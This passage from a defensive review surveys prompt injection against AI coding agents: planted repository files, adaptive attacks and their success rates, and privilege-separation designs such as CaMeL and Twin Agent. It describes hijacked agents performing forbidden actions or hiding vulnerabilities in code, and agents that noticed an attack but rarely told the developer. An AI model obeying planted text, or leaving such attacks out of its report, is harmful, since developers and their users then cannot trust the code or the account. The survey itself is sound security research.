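The planted files had no consistent effect. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, depending on the agent and the version of the file. Of 204 pairs of attempts with and without a planted file, 30 had one secure and one insecure result, and the attempt with the file was the secure one in 15 of those. But each agent tried each task only once per condition, so the study could not distinguish a change of less than about 17 points from chance.

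Noticing the attack didn't reliably protect the code either. In 18 sessions, the agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning. Compared with the same tasks without the file, the code went from secure to insecure in three of these sessions and from insecure to secure in two. The agent mentioned the file in its final message to the developer in only 4 of the 18 sessions. Claude Code never called the file an attack, but it named the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one, it said it had left out checks because of the file's instructions, which would give a reviewer reason to look closer.

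### Why prompt injection may never go away

People often compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the data separately so that it never treats the data as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models can't have the same protection.

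A language model receives its instructions and the text it should work on as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. It has no built-in boundary between the two. Developers can train it to prioritize its instructions, or label outside text as data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated".

He recommends assuming that an attacker can mislead the model, and limiting the damage with safeguards that don't use a language model. One rule he cites is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent that reads a stranger's bug report could then do only what the stranger could do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

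Defences inside the model have a poor record against adaptive attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The original tests used a fixed set of attacks chosen before the defence existed. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

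Repetition also helps the attacker. In one test in coding environments, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks consistently. Newer models may do better, but even a low success rate is a problem for an agent that reads bug reports from the public all day.

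### Separating reading from acting

Privilege separation divides an agent into a part that reads untrusted text but can't act and a part that acts without reading that text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

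In the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model plans the work and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels, so the privileged model can use them without receiving any untrusted text. For example, it can send an email to the address stored under a label without receiving the address itself.

The code-then-execute pattern goes further by having the privileged model first write a short program. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss, the program reads the calendar, has another model format the entries, and sends the result to the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't change the recipient or add another action.

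The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, from Google and ETH Zurich. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), its interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking and email, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within its threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens. CaMeL's developers also showed that information can leak through side effects, such as whether the program raises an error.

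This approach is hard to apply to coding, because an agent can't plan a fix before it has read the bug report. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested strict separation on real bugs from GitHub, letting nothing pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one. The separation stopped every attack, but the agent fixed no bugs.

Two designs from overlapping teams at Berkeley let a little information through. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The quarantined agent reads a bug report and returns the bug's type and the files and lines that seem relevant, none of which can contain an instruction. A planning agent uses this to write three possible fixes. A judge that has seen the bug report picks one but can return only its number.

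Twin Agent instead allows short text. Its Explore Agent reads the bug report, follows the Safe Agent's progress, and at each step can send it a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next. A detector screens each hint for signs of an attack, and only the Safe Agent can run commands. The design relies on the observation that strong models are hard to mislead with very short text.

Both teams used GPT-5.2 on similar sets of bugs.

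| Design | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, Jacob and colleagues' tasks | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Numbers and fixed choices only | 45.0% | 0% |
| No defence, Hu and colleagues' tasks | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strict separation | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| Twin Agent, adaptive attack | 62.5% | 4.7% |

In the adaptive test, the researchers designed the attack with knowledge of Twin Agent. They could take over the Explore Agent every time, but the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in only 11 of 232 tasks. When they repeated those 11 tasks five times each, all 55 attacks failed, so Hu and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to chance. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each hostile bug report had an independent 4.7% chance of success, submitting 50 would give an attacker about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

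The test also left out attacks that adapt over several steps because they would have cost too much to run. Twin Agent has no formal guarantee. At this hint length, it costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. Longer hints helped it fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed.

On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks and CaMeL 30.9%. Hu and colleagues had limited CaMeL to fewer retries than its default, but its original result with this model was still only about 35%. CaMeL completed 77% with OpenAI's o3, so how much this kind of separation reduces task completion depends heavily on the model.

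Another approach keeps a single agent and checks each of its tool calls against a list of permissions. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, with a small open-weight model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack, written by hand, and acknowledge that it may have been weak. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on the same principle.

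### What separation leaves open for code

In both bug-fixing experiments, the attacker wanted the agent to create or delete a file, which is easy to detect afterwards. An attacker who wants to plant a vulnerability in the finished program may not need the agent to do anything forbidden, because editing code is the agent's job. Jacob and colleagues say their design doesn't prevent deception. For example, a false bug report could still direct the agent to the wrong lines.

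Asking the user to confirm risky actions doesn't close this gap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked coding agent can put the harmful behaviour into the code itself, where a user will struggle to notice it. The safest design they consider for coding agents shows the agent only a strictly formatted description of outside code, such as the names of its functions, but the agent then loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

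Both Berkeley designs also treat the repository as trusted. The agent that can run commands can read every file in it, so the designs offer no protection against hostile text already there, such as a planted memory file. A team can treat fewer sources as trusted, but the agent will then have less information.

GitHub uses privilege separation in Agentic Workflows, a service that runs coding agents automatically. The agent works in a sandbox with read-only access and no secrets, and can only propose changes. A separate job with limited permissions applies them. Before it does, an automatic check looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the service as a set of layers, each of which limits the damage if a layer above it fails.

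An attacker who takes over the agent therefore can't change the repository directly, but can still have the agent propose vulnerable code, which has to get past the automatic check and any human review. GitHub also warns that custom steps and integrations need a separate security review.

### The long tail of rare flaws

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* criticises the whole approach of using AI checkers and AI attackers to secure AI-written code. The most valuable vulnerabilities often appear only under a rare combination of conditions. A check with a limited budget will miss many of them, and a more persistent attacker may find them later. A check that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the code has no vulnerabilities.

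If, hypothetically, one random input in 100,000 triggers a flaw, a team that tries 10,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of finding it, while an attacker who tries a million is almost certain to. Neither good checkers nor good attackers search at random. The attacker may also have a better model than the team had, especially if the code is a year old.

The paper proposes instead to enforce security while the model writes the code, using fixed rules that the model can't break. For example, a rule could require a length check before every access to a list in memory. Most language models write from beginning to end, so a rule may have to be applied before the relevant check has appeared. The paper therefore favours diffusion models, which draft the whole program and then refine it. It argues that this could work because most security fixes change only a line or two in one place, but it reports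 no experiment.

Formal proof can also give a guarantee, but someone has to state what the program should do. Astrogator, a system the paper describes, has the user confirm a precise description of the task, then checks the code against it. It verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. According to the paper, this approach probably doesn't suit vibe coding, because people who accept every change without reading it may also accept a wrong description.

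### Making whole classes of flaw impossible

Security by construction means choosing programming languages and tools that rule out certain flaws. The best evidence that it works comes from Android, where Google uses Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, 1.1 per million, would be about 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, which could explain part of the difference but probably not most of it.

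Rust also saved developers time, unlike most of the gates described earlier. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These figures come mostly from human programmers at Google, so the time savings may not carry over to agents, although the compiler applies the same rules to code that agents write.

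The one vulnerability was in an image library, in Rust code marked "unsafe", where programmers can switch off some of the language's protections. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. The flaw could have let a program write past the end of its memory. Android's memory allocator, a second layer that works differently from Rust's protections, made the flaw impossible to exploit by placing protected areas around large blocks of memory. Google fixed the flaw before release.

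Safe interfaces, such as parameterised queries and the argument lists in the mount service, do the same for other kinds of flaw. An attacker can't get around these protections by trying more inputs. If planted text persuades an agent to avoid the safe interface, the change is often easy to detect. A gate can hold any new "unsafe" block or shell call for human approval without determining whether the code is exploitable.

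The main objection is that rules and proofs cover only the properties someone has stated. Rust doesn't determine who may read a private message, and a proof can't reveal that the specification left out a permission check. The flaws in LocalAI and MyTube could occur in any language. Coding agents also already did best on memory safety in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, and memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025.

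### Five designs compared

The table compares five designs without a sandbox, which could limit the damage in any of them.

| Design | What an attacker must influence | What remains if one layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The model's training or anything it reads | Nothing |
| Model and fixed rules | The model, so that it writes a flaw the rules don't cover | If the model fails, the rules still catch the flaws they describe |
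| Model, rules, AI review and human approval | The model and the AI reviewer, possibly with the same text, while keeping the change ordinary enough for a person to approve | The other checks, if they don't miss the same flaw |
| Model and tests by execution | The model, so that it writes a flaw the tests don't trigger, or the tests themselves | If the model fails, the tests still catch the flaws they trigger |
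| Security by construction | The specification, the permitted exceptions or code outside the guarantee | If the model fails, the guarantee still holds for the properties it covers |

An attacker who only studies the released program needs a flaw that slipped through by accident. A second or third check makes such flaws less likely, even if the checks share some blind spots.

Against planted text or a tampered model, it matters more whether a layer depends on a language model. The design with AI review and human approval has the most layers, but planted text may mislead both models, and the person may still approve the change, just as most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Fixed rules, saved attack tests and a compiler can't follow instructions hidden in a bug report. To keep that advantage, a team has to stop the agent from editing the rules and tests or suppressing their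 alarms.

These comparisons are inferred from results on separate parts of a layered design, because each experiment covers only some of the parts. Tessa and colleagues tested hostile prompts on one method at a time, and only PromSec used a scanner to repair its code. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured the security of the code but added no reviewer or gate. The tests of privilege separation measured harmful actions, not vulnerabilities. Narisetty and colleagues propose a standard adaptive test for defences outside the model, but they assume that the attacker can't alter the model's weights. No published study appears to measure how often planted text or a tampered model gets a vulnerability past a scanner, an AI reviewer, attack tests and a human approver working together.
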